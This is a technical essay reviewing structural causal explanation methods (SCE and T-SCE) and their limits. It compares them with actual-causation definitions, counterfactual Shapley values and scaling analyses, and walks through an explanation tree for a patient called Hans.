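A wrong explanation can reveal a wrong graph, so an expert's correct explanations might help an algorithm learn a better one. To test this, Zečević and colleagues generated 70 random linear SCMs and used a graph learner to infer 70 more graphs. They asked 50 random why-questions of each, producing 7,000 explanations. Because SCE outputs discrete codes, it cannot be used directly in gradient-based optimisation, so they trained a neural network on the explanations to imitate it. They then used this network to penalise NOTEARS whenever its current graph led to explanations that differed from the correct ones.

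The researchers then used NOTEARS to recover each graph from only 10 data samples, with and without the penalty. The penalised runs also used between 1 and 50 correct explanations. The paper plots the error distributions and reports fewer false arrows with the penalty. In the graph it displays, which is the one that improved most, several false arrows into one variable disappear and a true arrow that NOTEARS had missed appears. The researchers write that more experiments would be necessary to claim a significant improvement.

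Their interpretation is that a model learns more efficiently when it is under pressure to explain what it has learned. A simpler interpretation is that the correct explanations help because they come from the true model, and each discloses some of its arrows and signs. Fifty of them can disclose most of a small graph, so they should help a learner that otherwise has only ten data points. A fair control would give NOTEARS the same facts as a plain list of arrows. Without that control, the experiment supports the value of expert knowledge but provides little evidence on whether sentences are a good way to deliver it.

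### The survey

The 22 participants filled in a questionnaire about the same four subjects, which had two, three, three and four variables. For each pair of variables, they said whether one causes the other and in which direction. If a variable had several causes, they ranked them by impact. They saw names and pictures but no data. Zečević and colleagues merged the answers in two ways. "Mode" takes the whole graph that participants drew most often, and "greedy" takes the most popular answer for each arrow separately, which can produce a graph that nobody drew.

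The sentences from the mode graphs matched the reference on all four subjects, including the full sentence about Hans. Those from the greedy graphs failed to match only on recovery, where participants disagreed about the sign of the arrow from "pre-condition". Some seem to have read the term as the length of a patient's medical history, which lowers the chance of recovery, and others as the patient's general well-being, which raises it. The researchers conclude that the human graphs are superior to the learned ones.

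The comparison is uneven because the algorithms worked from data without variable names, and the people were shown the names but no data. Anyone who sees the words "age" and "health" can draw the arrow between them without statistics. The comparison also covers only the graphs. The same algorithm generated all the sentences, and the participants did not evaluate any of them, unlike the 382 raters in the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues.

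A matching sentence is also weaker evidence of a correct graph than it seems. No participant drew an arrow from pre-condition to treatment, although that link makes the kidney-stone figures misleading. The sentence about why a patient did not recover was still correct because it uses only the arrows into recovery. If the question had been why he received the treatment, the expected answer would have been his pre-condition, which could not have been derived from any graph made from the participants' answers.

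Zečević and colleagues returned to the last two experiments in *Causal Articulation Theory*. They ran a user study on how well the articulated explanations align with human causal judgments, and they investigated using explanations as a regularizer, a penalty applied during graph learning.

### What "because" establishes

Suppose now that the graph and the coefficients are correct. Let Y ← 0.1X + U, where X averages 50 and U averages 0, so that Y averages 5. In one case X is 60 and U is 4, so Y is 10. The coefficient is positive and X and Y are both above their means, so SCE gives the explanation that Y is high because X is high.

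If we set X to 50 and keep U at 4, Y falls to 9, which is still well above the average. X contributes one of the five points that separate this case from the mean, and U contributes the other four. Courts use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused a harm, by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the act. X fails this test because Y would still have been well above the average with X at 50.

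In a second case, X is again 60 but U is −0.5. Y is then 5.5, and SCE generates the same sentence as before. This time, setting X to 50 lowers Y to 4.5, which is below the average, so X passes the test. *Causal Articulation Theory* lists robustness to randomness in the unmodelled variables among the approach's strengths, but in this pair of cases that robustness means one sentence covers two quite different situations.

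SCE could distinguish them using only the five numbers it already collects for each arrow. When Y is high, replacing X with its mean removes the excess exactly when

α(x − μˣ) ≥ y − μʸ

This compares 1 with 5 in the first case and 1 with 0.5 in the second. The explanation rules keep only the signs of these quantities and discard their magnitudes, which the but-for test needs. In a linear model, "because X is high" therefore shows that Y would have been lower with an average X and the other direct causes unchanged, but not that Y would have stopped being high.

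The but-for test has difficulties of its own. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, consider two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn it down. Had the first arsonist stayed at home, the forest would still have burned, and the same is true of the second. The test clears both of them. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause avoids this result. Put informally, X = x is an actual cause of an event if

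- X = x and the event both occurred;
- there is another value x′ of X and some setting of other variables, W = w′, under which the event would not have occurred, whereas with W = w′ and X back at x it would have;
- no part of X = x would be enough by itself (this matters when X stands for several variables).

The formal version puts further restrictions on W. To test the first arsonist's match, let W be the second match and set it to "not dropped". The forest then burns if the first match is dropped and survives if it isn't, so the first match is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

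The numerical example has no other variable to adjust, but the definition allows any alternative value of X that the model permits, not only the average. With U at 4, Y stays above 5 until X drops to 10. So X = 60 is an actual cause of Y being above average if X can be as low as 10, but not if, for example, X never goes below 30. The answer also depends on how the event is described, because if the event is that Y equals exactly 10, any change to X undoes it.

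SCE cannot express these distinctions. In a different forest, both matches might be needed to start the fire. As long as fires and dropped matches are both rare, SCE would report for either forest that the fire occurred because the first match fell and because the second match fell, even though removing one match would prevent the fire only in the forest where both are needed.

Halpern and Pearl also distinguish causes from explanations, and hold that an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows. Someone who knows that a man worked with asbestos, but not that asbestos causes lung cancer, needs to hear about the causal link, while someone who knows the link needs to hear about his job. SCE produces the same explanation for every reader, so a doctor who asks about Hans is told that he is old, even if the doctor already knows this.

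Rödling and colleagues have a reply to the numerical example in their footnote separating "why" from counterfactuals. On their account, SCE reports the direction in which each cause pushes and is not meant to identify what the outcome depended on. This is consistent with the algorithm, but not with how Zečević and colleagues first presented it. Their earlier paper calls "Why?" the typical counterfactual question, gives the example of whether aspirin cured a headache, and suggests that SCE might be compared with definitions of actual causation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise holds that why-questions require counterfactual reasoning, because answering them means undoing events and simulating what would have followed. Researchers can define "why" more narrowly, but the explanation given to the doctor uses the ordinary word "because" without the footnote.

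### Reporting a share of the outcome

One remedy is to report how much each cause contributed. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) begin with the natural total effect of a set of causes. This is the actual outcome minus the outcome the same individual would have had if those causes had taken the values of a randomly drawn member of the population, averaged over the draws. For X in the numerical example, the average alternative outcome is 0.1 × 50 + 4 = 9, so the effect is 10 − 9 = +1. SCE's "because" corresponds to the plus sign, while the size of the effect shows that X accounts for one point out of the five.

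When there are several causes, Lee and colleagues add them to the set one at a time, record how much each addition changes the total effect, and average over every possible order. Each cause's average is its counterfactual Shapley value, named after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the earlier example, either of two matches can burn the forest. If people rarely drop matches, replacing one match with its usual value changes nothing, while replacing both prevents the fire, an effect of 1. Whichever match is added second therefore gets the whole effect, and averaging over the two orders gives each match ½.

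In the forest that needs both matches, replacing either one alone prevents the fire, so the match added first gets the whole effect and the average is again ½ each. The final values are therefore the same for both forests, and SCE does not distinguish them either. The natural total effects of the separate sets differ (0 for a single match in one forest and 1 in the other), but averaging removes the difference. Lee and colleagues prove that the full collection of these effects is enough to determine the causes of an event, but the collection grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they introduce the Shapley values as a summary.

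They also set out three requirements for such scores. A variable that could not have affected the outcome, given everything observed, must get a score of zero. A variable must get a non-zero score if any method that meets the first requirement could give it one. An unusual cause should count for more than a usual one, so that lightning explains a forest fire better than the presence of oxygen does. They prove that counterfactual Shapley values meet all three, though the second has exceptions that almost never arise. SCE also meets the first requirement in a linear model, since every arrow has an effect for everyone, but problems arise when effects vary from person to person.

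### Non-linear effects

SCE has one coefficient per arrow, and Rödling and colleagues acknowledge that T-SCE inherits this linearity assumption. Suppose that eating more improves health up to a point and harms it beyond that point:

health ← 50 − (food − 60)² / 100 + U

If food intake is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and U averages 0, the best straight line through the data has a positive slope of 0.2, because more people eat too little than too much. A patient with an intake of 95 and a U of 0 has a health of 37.75, compared with a population average of about 40.7. SCE combines his high intake with the positive coefficient and produces the explanation that his health is poor although he eats a lot. The coefficient is a fair summary of the population, but "although" is the wrong word for this patient. He is overeating, and his health would be 49 with an average intake of 50.

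A second difficulty arises when one cause changes the effect of another. Running into the Goomba earns Mario nine points if he has the power-up and ends the game if he doesn't, so no single sign on an arrow from collision to score can be right in both situations.

Lee and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could explain individual cases correctly. They used images of coloured handwritten digits in which hue was strongly correlated with the digit, except that the zeros were entirely white, so changing their hue would make no difference. One classifier used the colours, and another was given only greyscale versions. Ordinary Shapley values, which rely on correlations, gave the two classifiers identical attributions. A version based on interventions distinguished them, but because it averaged over all images, it still attributed influence to hue when the colour classifier was given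 a zero. For those images, the counterfactual values correctly gave bounds on hue's influence that included 0. In a similar test with photographs of faces, where one classifier had learned to use smiling as a clue to whether a mouth was open, the counterfactual values again distinguished the two classifiers (p < 0.001, with 20 images in each of four groups).

This accuracy requires knowledge that is hard to get. Lee and colleagues report bounds for the digits because the data do not determine the counterfactual values exactly, and they stress that data alone almost never identify an SCM. SCE requires much less knowledge, only the arrows, their signs and a few averages. If a system is roughly linear and nothing more is known about it, SCE's coarse answer may be the most that is justified.

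### Hidden common causes

The signs are often hard to establish, especially when a cause is missing from the records. Zečević and colleagues state that their definition of SCE does not cover hidden confounders and leave the problem to future work. In the kidney-stone example without stone size, SCE generates the same sentence whether the modeller marks a hidden common cause in the graph or suspects none, so the reader does not learn of her suspicion. Zečević and colleagues propose adding "because of an unknown reason", but the explanation would still present the inferior treatment as a factor in the patient's favour.

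Better estimation methods help, but hidden confounders still cause errors. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on synthetic tables from known SCMs, some with hidden confounders, to predict how much setting each variable would change the outcome. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects on new linear models without confounding, and 0.74 on linear models with a hidden confounder. For variables that had no effect, the average error rose from 0.02 to 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome. An SCE built on estimates like these would sometimes use "because" for a variable that has no effect, in wording as definite as for a real cause.

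### The comparison group

Even with perfect coefficients, the choice of comparison group can reverse an explanation, as it did for the clause about Hans's nutrition once Kurt was no longer in the data. Lee and colleagues treat the comparison as part of the question. Their attributions also change with the population that supplies the alternative values. For example, "Why is economic growth in the United States 2%?" has one answer if the questioner expected 5% and another if growth elsewhere is negative. SCE also makes a comparison, but the sentence it generates doesn't identify the group.

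The generalisation by Rödling and colleagues lets a question use another statistic in place of the mean, but contributions add up to the gap only when the reference values are means. In the earlier example with Y ← 0.1X + U, suppose that X and U are independent and normally distributed, with means of 50 and 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 2. The tenth percentiles are then about 37.2 for X, −2.6 for U and 2.1 for Y. The value for Y is higher than the other two would imply (0.1 × 37.2 − 2.6 is about 1.2), because few cases are low on both X and U. A person with X = 38 and U = −2.5 has Y = 1.3, which is below the tenth percentile, so "Why is Y so low?" is a valid question. Since 38 is above the tenth percentile for X, the rules produce the explanation that Y is low although X is high, but this person's X is 12 points below average.

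## Why does the static method scale poorly?

Every example so far has had only a handful of variables, most of them measured once. Once someone has supplied the graph and its coefficients, structural causal explanations (SCE) need the records only to compute population means, and a computer can average millions of rows in moments. More records help, because they make the means more precise and give a graph learner more data to learn from. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Rödling and colleagues write that these explanations "work for small data only", which is misleading if "data" means records. The synthetic patient data in the same paper consist of 10,000 records with 50 time steps each, or two million numbers for the four variables.

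Rödling and colleagues write in their introduction that SCE supports only static systems with a small number of variables. This limitation covers several largely unrelated problems. With many variables, the sentences in an explanation become unreadable and the graph is hard to learn. An explanation based on a static graph also cannot refer to earlier values or allow for a mechanism that changes.

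### Many variables

As Zečević and colleagues describe it, SCE's recursion follows every directed path that leads to the variable in question, so it visits a variable once for each path from it. In the worst case, each variable directly causes all the later ones, and a question about the last of n variables takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ calls, which is eight for four variables and 524,288 for twenty. The rule against repeating causes would keep most of these out of the explanation. With twenty variables, though, the sentence would still have to fit up to 19 causes into a string of "because", "although" and "which is" clauses.

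Somebody also has to supply the graph. Four variables allow 543 different acyclic graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the one that best fits the data is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. NOTEARS avoids this search by using smooth optimisation, but the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of variables. Going from four variables to 200 therefore requires roughly 125,000 times as much computation per step.

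Bayesian methods average over many possible graphs instead of choosing one. For each variable, they must sum scores over all possible sets of parents, and 20 candidate parents give more than a million sets. *How to Marginalize in Causal Structure Learning?* (2025) points out that earlier methods therefore consider only the most likely candidates. A real cause that is excluded at this step can never appear in an explanation, and the explanation gives no sign that anything is missing.

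Data recorded over time make learning easier in one respect, since a later value cannot cause an earlier one. When Rödling and colleagues learned graphs for their game, they allowed arrows only from one frame to the next. This fixes the direction of every arrow in advance, but it also rules out any effect within a single frame.

### Changing mechanisms and missing history

SCE also makes errors when the mechanism changes, because it uses a single coefficient per arrow. Rödling and colleagues suggest that nutrition might get worse with age during adolescence, because of alcohol and junk food, and improve with age after 25. Take a 24-year-old who eats worse than the average person aged 25 or under. The coefficient for that group is negative and he is older than its average, so he eats badly because of his age. Using the positive coefficient from the adult population, SCE would instead explain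 that he eats badly although he is older than the others. This error can occur with only two variables, so it does not depend on the number of variables. T-SCE addresses it by keeping a separate graph for each context, which is a condition, such as "aged 25 or under", in which a particular graph applies.

The lack of history is a more common problem. In the synthetic patient data, each new value is 0.4 times what the static equation gives plus 0.6 times the previous year's value. The static equation for mobility is 0.5 × health, so, leaving out the noise,

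mobility this year = 0.2 × health this year + 0.6 × mobility last year

Suppose a patient's health is 10 points above average this year, but his mobility was 10 points below average last year. His health raises this year's mobility by 2 points and his earlier mobility lowers it by 6, so he is 4 points less mobile than average. The static graph has only one node for mobility, so it cannot include last year's value. SCE would therefore report only that his mobility is bad although his health is good, and the carry-over from last year would be part of the unmodelled influence.

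### The full-time graph

With its separate copy of every variable for each time step, the full-time graph gives last year's mobility a node of its own. The equation for variable j at time t is

Xₜʲ ← fʲ(Paₜʲ, Uₜʲ)

where the parents Paₜʲ can come from the same time step or from earlier ones. Arrows between time steps always run forwards, so the graph has no cycles as long as the arrows within each step form none. The function fʲ has no time index because modellers usually assume that the process is stationary, with the same mechanisms at work at every step.

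For Hans, Rödling and colleagues keep the four static arrows within each year and add an arrow from each variable to its copy in the next year.

| Variable this year | Its direct causes |
|---|---|
| Age | last year's age |
| Nutrition | last year's nutrition; this year's age |
| Health | last year's health; this year's age; this year's nutrition |
| Mobility | last year's mobility; this year's health |

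The new arrows all have positive coefficients, and the old ones keep their signs. Over 50 years the graph has 200 nodes and 396 arrows. The same arrows recur every year, so the modeller needs to know only eight coefficients, twice as many as before time was added. But there are now fifty times as many possible reasons.

SCE's recursion could run on this graph unchanged, but its output would be hard to follow. In the old nested style, an explanation that goes two steps back from Hans's mobility would read: "Hans's mobility is bad because of his bad mobility last year, which is due to his bad mobility the year before and his bad health last year, and because of his bad health this year, which is due to his bad health last year and his high age, although his food habits are good." This sentence contains seven reasons, one of them repeated, and covers only three years. Rödling and colleagues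 write that nested explanations inevitably become confusing as the number of explanatory variables grows, and they use a separate sentence for each variable.

### How fast the reasons multiply

Rödling and colleagues don't calculate how quickly the number of reasons grows, but simple arithmetic on the arrows gives the answer. Let the depth of a reason be the number of arrows between it and the question. The question about this year's mobility is at depth 0. Its two direct causes are at depth 1 and their five causes are at depth 2, and after that the numbers are 11, 21 and 36. At depth k, the recursion reaches

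1 + k + C(k, 2) + C(k+1, 3)

entries, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. The four terms count the entries for mobility, health, nutrition and age, in that order.

The formula comes from counting routes. At each step back, a route either stays with the same variable and moves to the previous year, or switches to another variable in the same year. One route stays with mobility throughout. A route that ends at health switches once, at any of the k steps, so there are k such routes. A route that ends at nutrition switches twice, from mobility to health and then to nutrition, so there are C(k, 2) such routes. Age can come directly after health, which takes two switches, or after nutrition, which takes three. That gives C(k, 2) + C(k, 3) routes, which equals C(k+1, 3). The whole sum simplifies to 1 + C(k+2, 3), so the number of entries grows polynomially, with the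 cube of the depth, and stays manageable for quite a while as depth increases.

Agents are different. Take the feedback loop between agent and environment again, but let the action depend on the agent's own previous action as well as on the current state:

Xₜ ← π(Sₜ, Xₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

The state still depends on the previous state and the previous action. Every variable now has two parents, so the number of entries doubles at each step and reaches 2ᵏ at depth k. The growth is exponential because state and action influence each other, so a route can switch back and forth between them for as long as the recording lasts, with two choices at every step. In Hans's graph, health has three parents, but the growth is only polynomial because routes can switch variables at most three times before they reach age, where there is only one way to continue. If the action depends only on the current state, the counts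 in the feedback loop are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two, which is slower than doubling but still exponential.

Adding one arrow, from last year's health to this year's nutrition, would have the same effect on Hans's graph. Health and nutrition would then influence each other over time, and the number of entries at depth k would become 2ᵏ⁺¹ − k − 1. Rödling and colleagues remark that nutrition might depend on past health as well as age, but they leave this out of their model.

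| Depth | Hans | Hans, with past health affecting nutrition | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 21 | 27 | 16 |
| 5 | 36 | 58 | 32 |
| 10 | 221 | 2,037 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,541 | 2,097,131 | 1,048,576 |

Almost all of these entries are repeats. For a question about an action, the first 20 steps of the state-action loop produce about two million entries, but they involve only 41 different nodes of the graph. The number of routes grows exponentially, and T-SCE avoids most of this growth by pruning and merging repeated reasons.

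However, the repeats do carry some information. Last year's health affects this year's mobility through this year's health (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) and through last year's mobility (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). Its total effect is 0.24, compared with 0.2 for this year's health, so a method that kept only one of the two routes would wrongly rank last year's health as less important.

### The cost of a stricter "because"

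SCE checks three signs for each arrow, so the complete 50-year graph needs only 396 checks if the program visits each arrow once. Testing Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause takes much more computation, because the program must search for a set of other variables to hold fixed while the suspected cause changes.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses Halpern's 2015 version of the definition of actual cause, in which analysts can hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Each yes-or-no variable can then play one of three roles: it belongs to the proposed cause, stays fixed, or follows its equation. With n variables, there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ ways to assign these roles so that at least one variable belongs to the proposed cause. That makes 211 combinations for the five features of a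 loan applicant in the paper's running example, and about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables, which is the number of nodes in Hans's graph after only seven years.

Checking one combination is quick because it takes a single run of the model. Finding a combination that works, or establishing that none does, is slower. If the proposed cause has several variables, the analyst must also rule out every smaller part of it as a cause. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, whose work Strobel and colleagues cite, showed that the problem is hard in general. They also identified tractable cases, including causal graphs that are trees and graphs that divide into a chain of narrow layers.

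A full-time graph with few variables per step and no arrow longer than one step resembles the layered case, which suggests that long histories are less of a problem than they seem. Suppose Hans's four variables are all yes-or-no, we know the unmodelled influences, and we want to test whether a single variable in the first year caused the outcome in the fiftieth. The four variables have at most 16 combinations of values in any year. The past affects next year only through this year's values, so we can work forwards and record which combinations could arise under some choice of what to hold fixed. For each combination, there are 16 choices of what to hold fixed the following year, so a year takes at most 16 × 16 = 256 checks, and 50 years take at most 12,800. With 20 variables per step, each step could take about 10¹² checks. The number of checks therefore depends far more on the number of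 variables per step than on the length of the history.

Strobel and colleagues also reduce the search, using a method called branch and bound. Their algorithm takes a proposed cause and groups together many choices of what to hold fixed. It then calculates the highest and lowest output the neural network could give for the group. If the prediction stays the same across that range, the algorithm discards the whole group. If the prediction changes everywhere in the range, the proposed cause passes the test. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the group in two and repeats the calculation on each half. With a limit of three minutes per case, it found all the minimal causes in models with up to 28 variables and finished two-thirds of the cases with 30. In 68.7% of cases there was more than one minimal cause, so a method that stopped at the first would often have given an incomplete answer.

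### Sampling instead of searching

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give up the exhaustive search and use Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a quantity from random samples. Halpern's definition asks whether any set of fixed variables reveals that the outcome depends on the suspected cause. Their method, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), estimates how often a randomly drawn set reveals it. Each round consists of these steps:

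1. Draw values for the unmodelled variables.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes to change and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values, to see whether the outcome persists.
4. Run it again with the suspects at alternative values, to see whether the outcome changes.

A suspect's score is an average over many such rounds, so it is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. In one example, a bank usually checks only men's credit and turns other applicants away. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets no loan. If the method never holds anything fixed, her credit scores higher than her gender (0.240 against 0.210), although the bank probably never checked it. If the method can also hold fixed whether she failed a credit check, her gender scores higher (0.263 against 0.199).

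Urbaniak and colleagues tested how the method scales on many copies of a standard puzzle in which two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks the bottle, the second would have broken it otherwise, and the method has to identify which thrower was responsible for each bottle. An exact search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables, where there are 65,025 combinations to check. The sampling method reached 73 to 145 variables, depending on the number of samples, and tried at most a few hundred combinations at each size. Its answers were right more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, up to about 60 variables according to the main text, or up to 73–89 according to an appendix. With equal numbers of samples, accuracy averaged 94.1% when the method held other variables fixed and 86.1% when it didn't.

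The gap between 17 and 145 variables partly reflects slow software, which makes the exact search a weak baseline. The experiments used at most ten test cases per size, so 17 variables required about 650,000 runs of a simple yes-or-no model, which an efficient program should finish in minutes at most. Strobel and colleagues' exact method handled 28 variables in three minutes, although on a different kind of problem.

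Urbaniak and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling does not reduce the computation needed in the worst case. If only one set of fixed variables out of a million reveals the dependence, a thousand random draws have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The bottle problem is much easier, because the bottles are independent and adding more fixed variables to a set that works never stops it from working. They also ran PCI on a commercial property-valuation model trained on millions of data points. They showed that it was feasible, but had no known right answers to compare its results with.

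PCI also needs a complete probabilistic model that can simulate counterfactual outcomes, and these simulations can be slow. *Structural Causal Circuits* (Busch, Willig et al., 2025) addresses this slowness by extending sum-product networks to interventions and counterfactuals. Sum-product networks store a probability distribution as a network of additions and multiplications, which allows queries about it to be computed in linear time. The paper demonstrates the extended networks on problems ranging from binary variables to physics simulations.

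Storing a distribution in such a network does not make every causal question fast to answer. One of the simplest ways to estimate a causal effect is to compare treatments within groups of similar patients, such as those with small or large kidney stones, and average over the groups. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) proves that this calculation remains hard in general, even when the observed data are available as a circuit with strong restrictions on its structure. Where circuits do make a counterfactual question fast to answer, an exact search for actual causes may still require answering exponentially many of them.

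## How does an explanation tree follow reasons through time?

In the earlier example of the patient whose health is good this year but whose mobility was poor last year, T-SCE explains that his mobility is bad mostly because it was bad last year, although his health is good. SCE cannot give this explanation because it cannot refer to last year. For longer histories, Rödling and colleagues replace SCE's nested list with an explanation tree, which has the question at its root and each node's reasons as its children. Each variable that needs explaining then gets its own sentence.

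### Questions and causes with dates

A why-question in T-SCE concerns one individual, one variable and one time step. At step t it is

Q := R(xₜ, φ(Xₜ))

where R is "less than" or "greater than" and φ(Xₜ) is the mean, or another population statistic, for that variable at that step. The method therefore compares Hans's mobility this year with other people's mobility this year. It still cannot compare Hans with himself. A patient whose mobility has collapsed since last year but remains above average gives rise to no valid question about why it is low, even though the collapse is what a doctor would want explained.

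The causal scenario, the set of five numbers that decides between "because" and "although", now has dates too:

C_XY := (α_X→Y, xₜ, yₖ, φ(Xₜ), φ(Yₖ))

The cause X occurs at step t and the effect Y at step k. The paper gives the condition t ≥ k, which would put the cause after its effect, so for questions about causes the condition must be t ≤ k. The test is otherwise the same as before. In a linear model, the gap between a patient and the mean is still the sum of his causes' contributions, as long as we measure each cause against the mean for its own year.

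Rödling and colleagues call the tests for "because" and "although" the fundamental rules. In their version, "mostly" has become a complementary rule that users can switch on or replace with their own rules.

### Growing the tree

The recursion starts from the question with a depth counter j at 0. It also needs the data, a maximum depth K and a set of causal graphs, one for each context. Leaving these inputs out of the notation, we can write the definition as

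E(X, j) = ( ⊕ EI(Z → X) for Z in Φ₁, ⊕ E(Z, j + 1) for Z in Φ₁ but not in Φ₂ )

with the second part empty once j reaches K. For each node, the program does the following:

1. It selects the graph that applies at that time step and looks up the node's direct causes. These make up Φ₁.
2. It attaches each cause to the tree as a child of the node. The explanation indicator, EI, stores the rule results along with the variable's name, time step and context.
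3. It repeats the procedure for each of those causes, except for any in Φ₂, the combinations of variable and time step that the tree already contains.

Lines in the tree run from an effect to its causes, opposite to the arrows in the causal graph. The same recursion can follow effects instead of causes, which gives an anticipative explanation. Read strictly, the definition produces one layer more than K, because a call at depth K still attaches its causes before it stops. Below, depth means the number of arrows between a reason and the question.

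Step 3 keeps the tree small. Without this check, a tree of depth 3 for a question about Hans's mobility has 19 nodes. Last year's health appears twice, once as a reason for last year's mobility and once as a reason for this year's health, and both copies have the same three reasons below them. Only 11 of the 19 nodes are distinct combinations of variable and year. At depth 10, the tree would have 726 nodes but only 39 distinct combinations. In Hans's graph, the number of distinct combinations at depth K is 4K − 1, so each extra layer adds four.

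The check does not delete the second mention of last year's health. It only stops the program from explaining the same thing twice, so at depth 3 the 11 combinations are connected by 15 arrows. Both of the routes by which last year's health affects this year's mobility therefore remain visible. (Strictly speaking, a tree with merged nodes is no longer a tree, and the paper's definition calls it a directed acyclic graph.)

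This check replaces Zečević and colleagues' stricter rule against repeating causes, so T-SCE can give Hans's age as a reason for both his poor health and his good nutrition.

### Choosing which causes to follow

A graph learned from data may contain dozens of weak arrows, so Rödling and colleagues define three versions of Φ₁: all the direct causes, only those whose coefficient exceeds a threshold θ in absolute value, or only the n strongest. The printed definition takes the union of the three sets. But the second and third are subsets of the first, so the union always contains every direct cause and nothing is pruned. The three must therefore be alternatives, from which the user picks one.

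The effect of pruning depends on the coefficients. In the synthetic patient data, starting ages are spread evenly between 30 and 80, and every new value includes random noise of about 3% of the mean. If the equations use each patient's actual values for the causes, the weights introduced earlier (0.4 for the static equations and 0.6 for the previous year's value) give the following coefficients.

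| Variable | Coefficient of its own value last year | Coefficients of this year's causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 0.6 | age 0.2 |
| Health | 0.6 | nutrition 0.24; age −0.08 |
| Mobility | 0.6 | health 0.2 |

If we keep only the two strongest causes of each variable, age drops out as a reason for health, and the explanation becomes that Hans's health is bad mostly because it was bad last year, although he eats well. A threshold of 0.1 has the same effect. If we keep only the strongest cause, every variable is explained by its own past, so the tree that explains Hans's mobility never reaches his health. The answer to the doctor is then that his mobility is bad because it was bad last year, and that it was bad last year because it was bad the year before.

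Pruning also shares the weakness of "mostly" in that it ranks causes by their coefficients rather than their contributions. If Hans is 30 years older than average and his nutrition is 5 points above average, age takes 2.4 points off this year's health and nutrition adds 1.2. Keeping only the two causes with the largest coefficients removes age and keeps nutrition, even though age contributes more. This is less of a worry for the very weak arrows that learned graphs tend to contain.

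### Hans's tree

Rödling and colleagues work through the question "Why is Hans' Mobility below average?" with a maximum depth of 3, all causes included and "mostly" switched on. Hans is old, well nourished, unhealthy and immobile in each relevant year. With the coefficients above, the tree consists of these reasons.

| Depth | What needs explaining | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low mobility this year | mostly because of low mobility last year; because of low health this year |
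| 1 | Low mobility last year | mostly because of low mobility two years ago; because of low health last year |
| 1 | Low health this year | mostly because of low health last year; because of high age this year; although nutrition is good this year |
| 2 | Low mobility two years ago | mostly because of low mobility three years ago; because of low health two years ago |
| 2 | Low health last year | mostly because of low health two years ago; because of high age last year; although nutrition was good last year |
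| 2 | High age this year | because of high age last year |
| 2 | Good nutrition this year | mostly because of good nutrition last year; because of high age this year |

The reasons for the items at depth 2 are at depth 3. These reasons are the leaves of the tree, and T-SCE gives no reasons for them.

The paper gives no rule for choosing K, but the coefficients suggest one. Mobility keeps 0.6 of its gap from the average each year, so 0.6³, or about 22%, of Hans's gap from three years ago remains today. A tree that stops three years back leaves that part unexplained. After ten years only 0.6% of a gap remains, so going further back would add almost nothing. A variable that changed more slowly would need a deeper tree.

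### From runs of reasons to sentences

In the table, the three rows about mobility have the same wording apart from the year, so one sentence can cover them. T-SCE finds such runs with its sequence indicator function, which takes each variable separately and works backwards from the latest time step. A variable's nodes get the same sequence number as long as the rule results for their reasons stay the same. Leaves get no number because they have no reasons. The nodes that share a number then become one sentence. In the published example, one sentence describes Hans's mobility as "consistently below average over the past three years". It gives two reasons, low health in the same year and low mobility the year before, and marks the second with the word "mostly".

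T-SCE starts a new sentence when the reasons change. In the published example, one sentence covers the two most recent years, when Hans's nutrition was above average because of his good nutrition the year before and his high age. A second sentence covers two years ago, when his nutrition was also above average, but because of his high age and despite low nutrition the year before.

Rödling and colleagues attribute this change to noise in the data, because the equations stayed the same. A little noise is enough to cause it. If Hans is 20 years older than average, his age adds 4 points to his nutrition. Nutrition one point below average in the previous year subtracts 0.6, and nutrition one point above average adds 0.6. He is well nourished in both cases, but the explanation needs a separate sentence only in the first.

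The published explanation has five sentences, one each for mobility, health and age, and two for nutrition. They cover three years for every variable, which is more than a limit of three arrows would allow. It takes four arrows to get from this year's mobility to the nutrition of two years ago, and a fifth to give a reason for that nutrition. The sentences do fit a limit of three years, with every same-year cause included. A second example in the paper also fits a limit counted in years. The question is about health, the depth is set to 2, and the answer covers two years of nutrition. Anyone who implements the method will have to decide whether the depth limit K counts arrows or years.

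Over three years, the four variables have 24 incoming arrows in total, and the five sentences account for all of them. If Hans's reasons had stayed the same for 50 years, four sentences would have been enough. The length of an explanation therefore depends much more on how often the reasons change than on how long the history is, which is an improvement on nested clauses.

But the word "consistently" implies more than the method checks, which is only that the signs stay the same throughout a run. A patient whose mobility goes from 12 points below average to 6 and then to 1 is recovering well, while one who goes from 1 point below to 6 and then to 12 is getting worse. Both patients get the same sentence if their reasons have the same signs.

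### Editing the finished tree

Rödling and colleagues sketch three ways of simplifying a tree once it exists, and describe all of them as informal.

**Path trimming** keeps one path from the question to a chosen node, together with the reasons close to that path. For instance, a doctor who wants to know how diet affects Hans's mobility could keep the path from mobility through health to nutrition. A "channel width" of 1 keeps only the path and the direct reasons for each variable on it. This leaves three variables to explain instead of the seven in the table.

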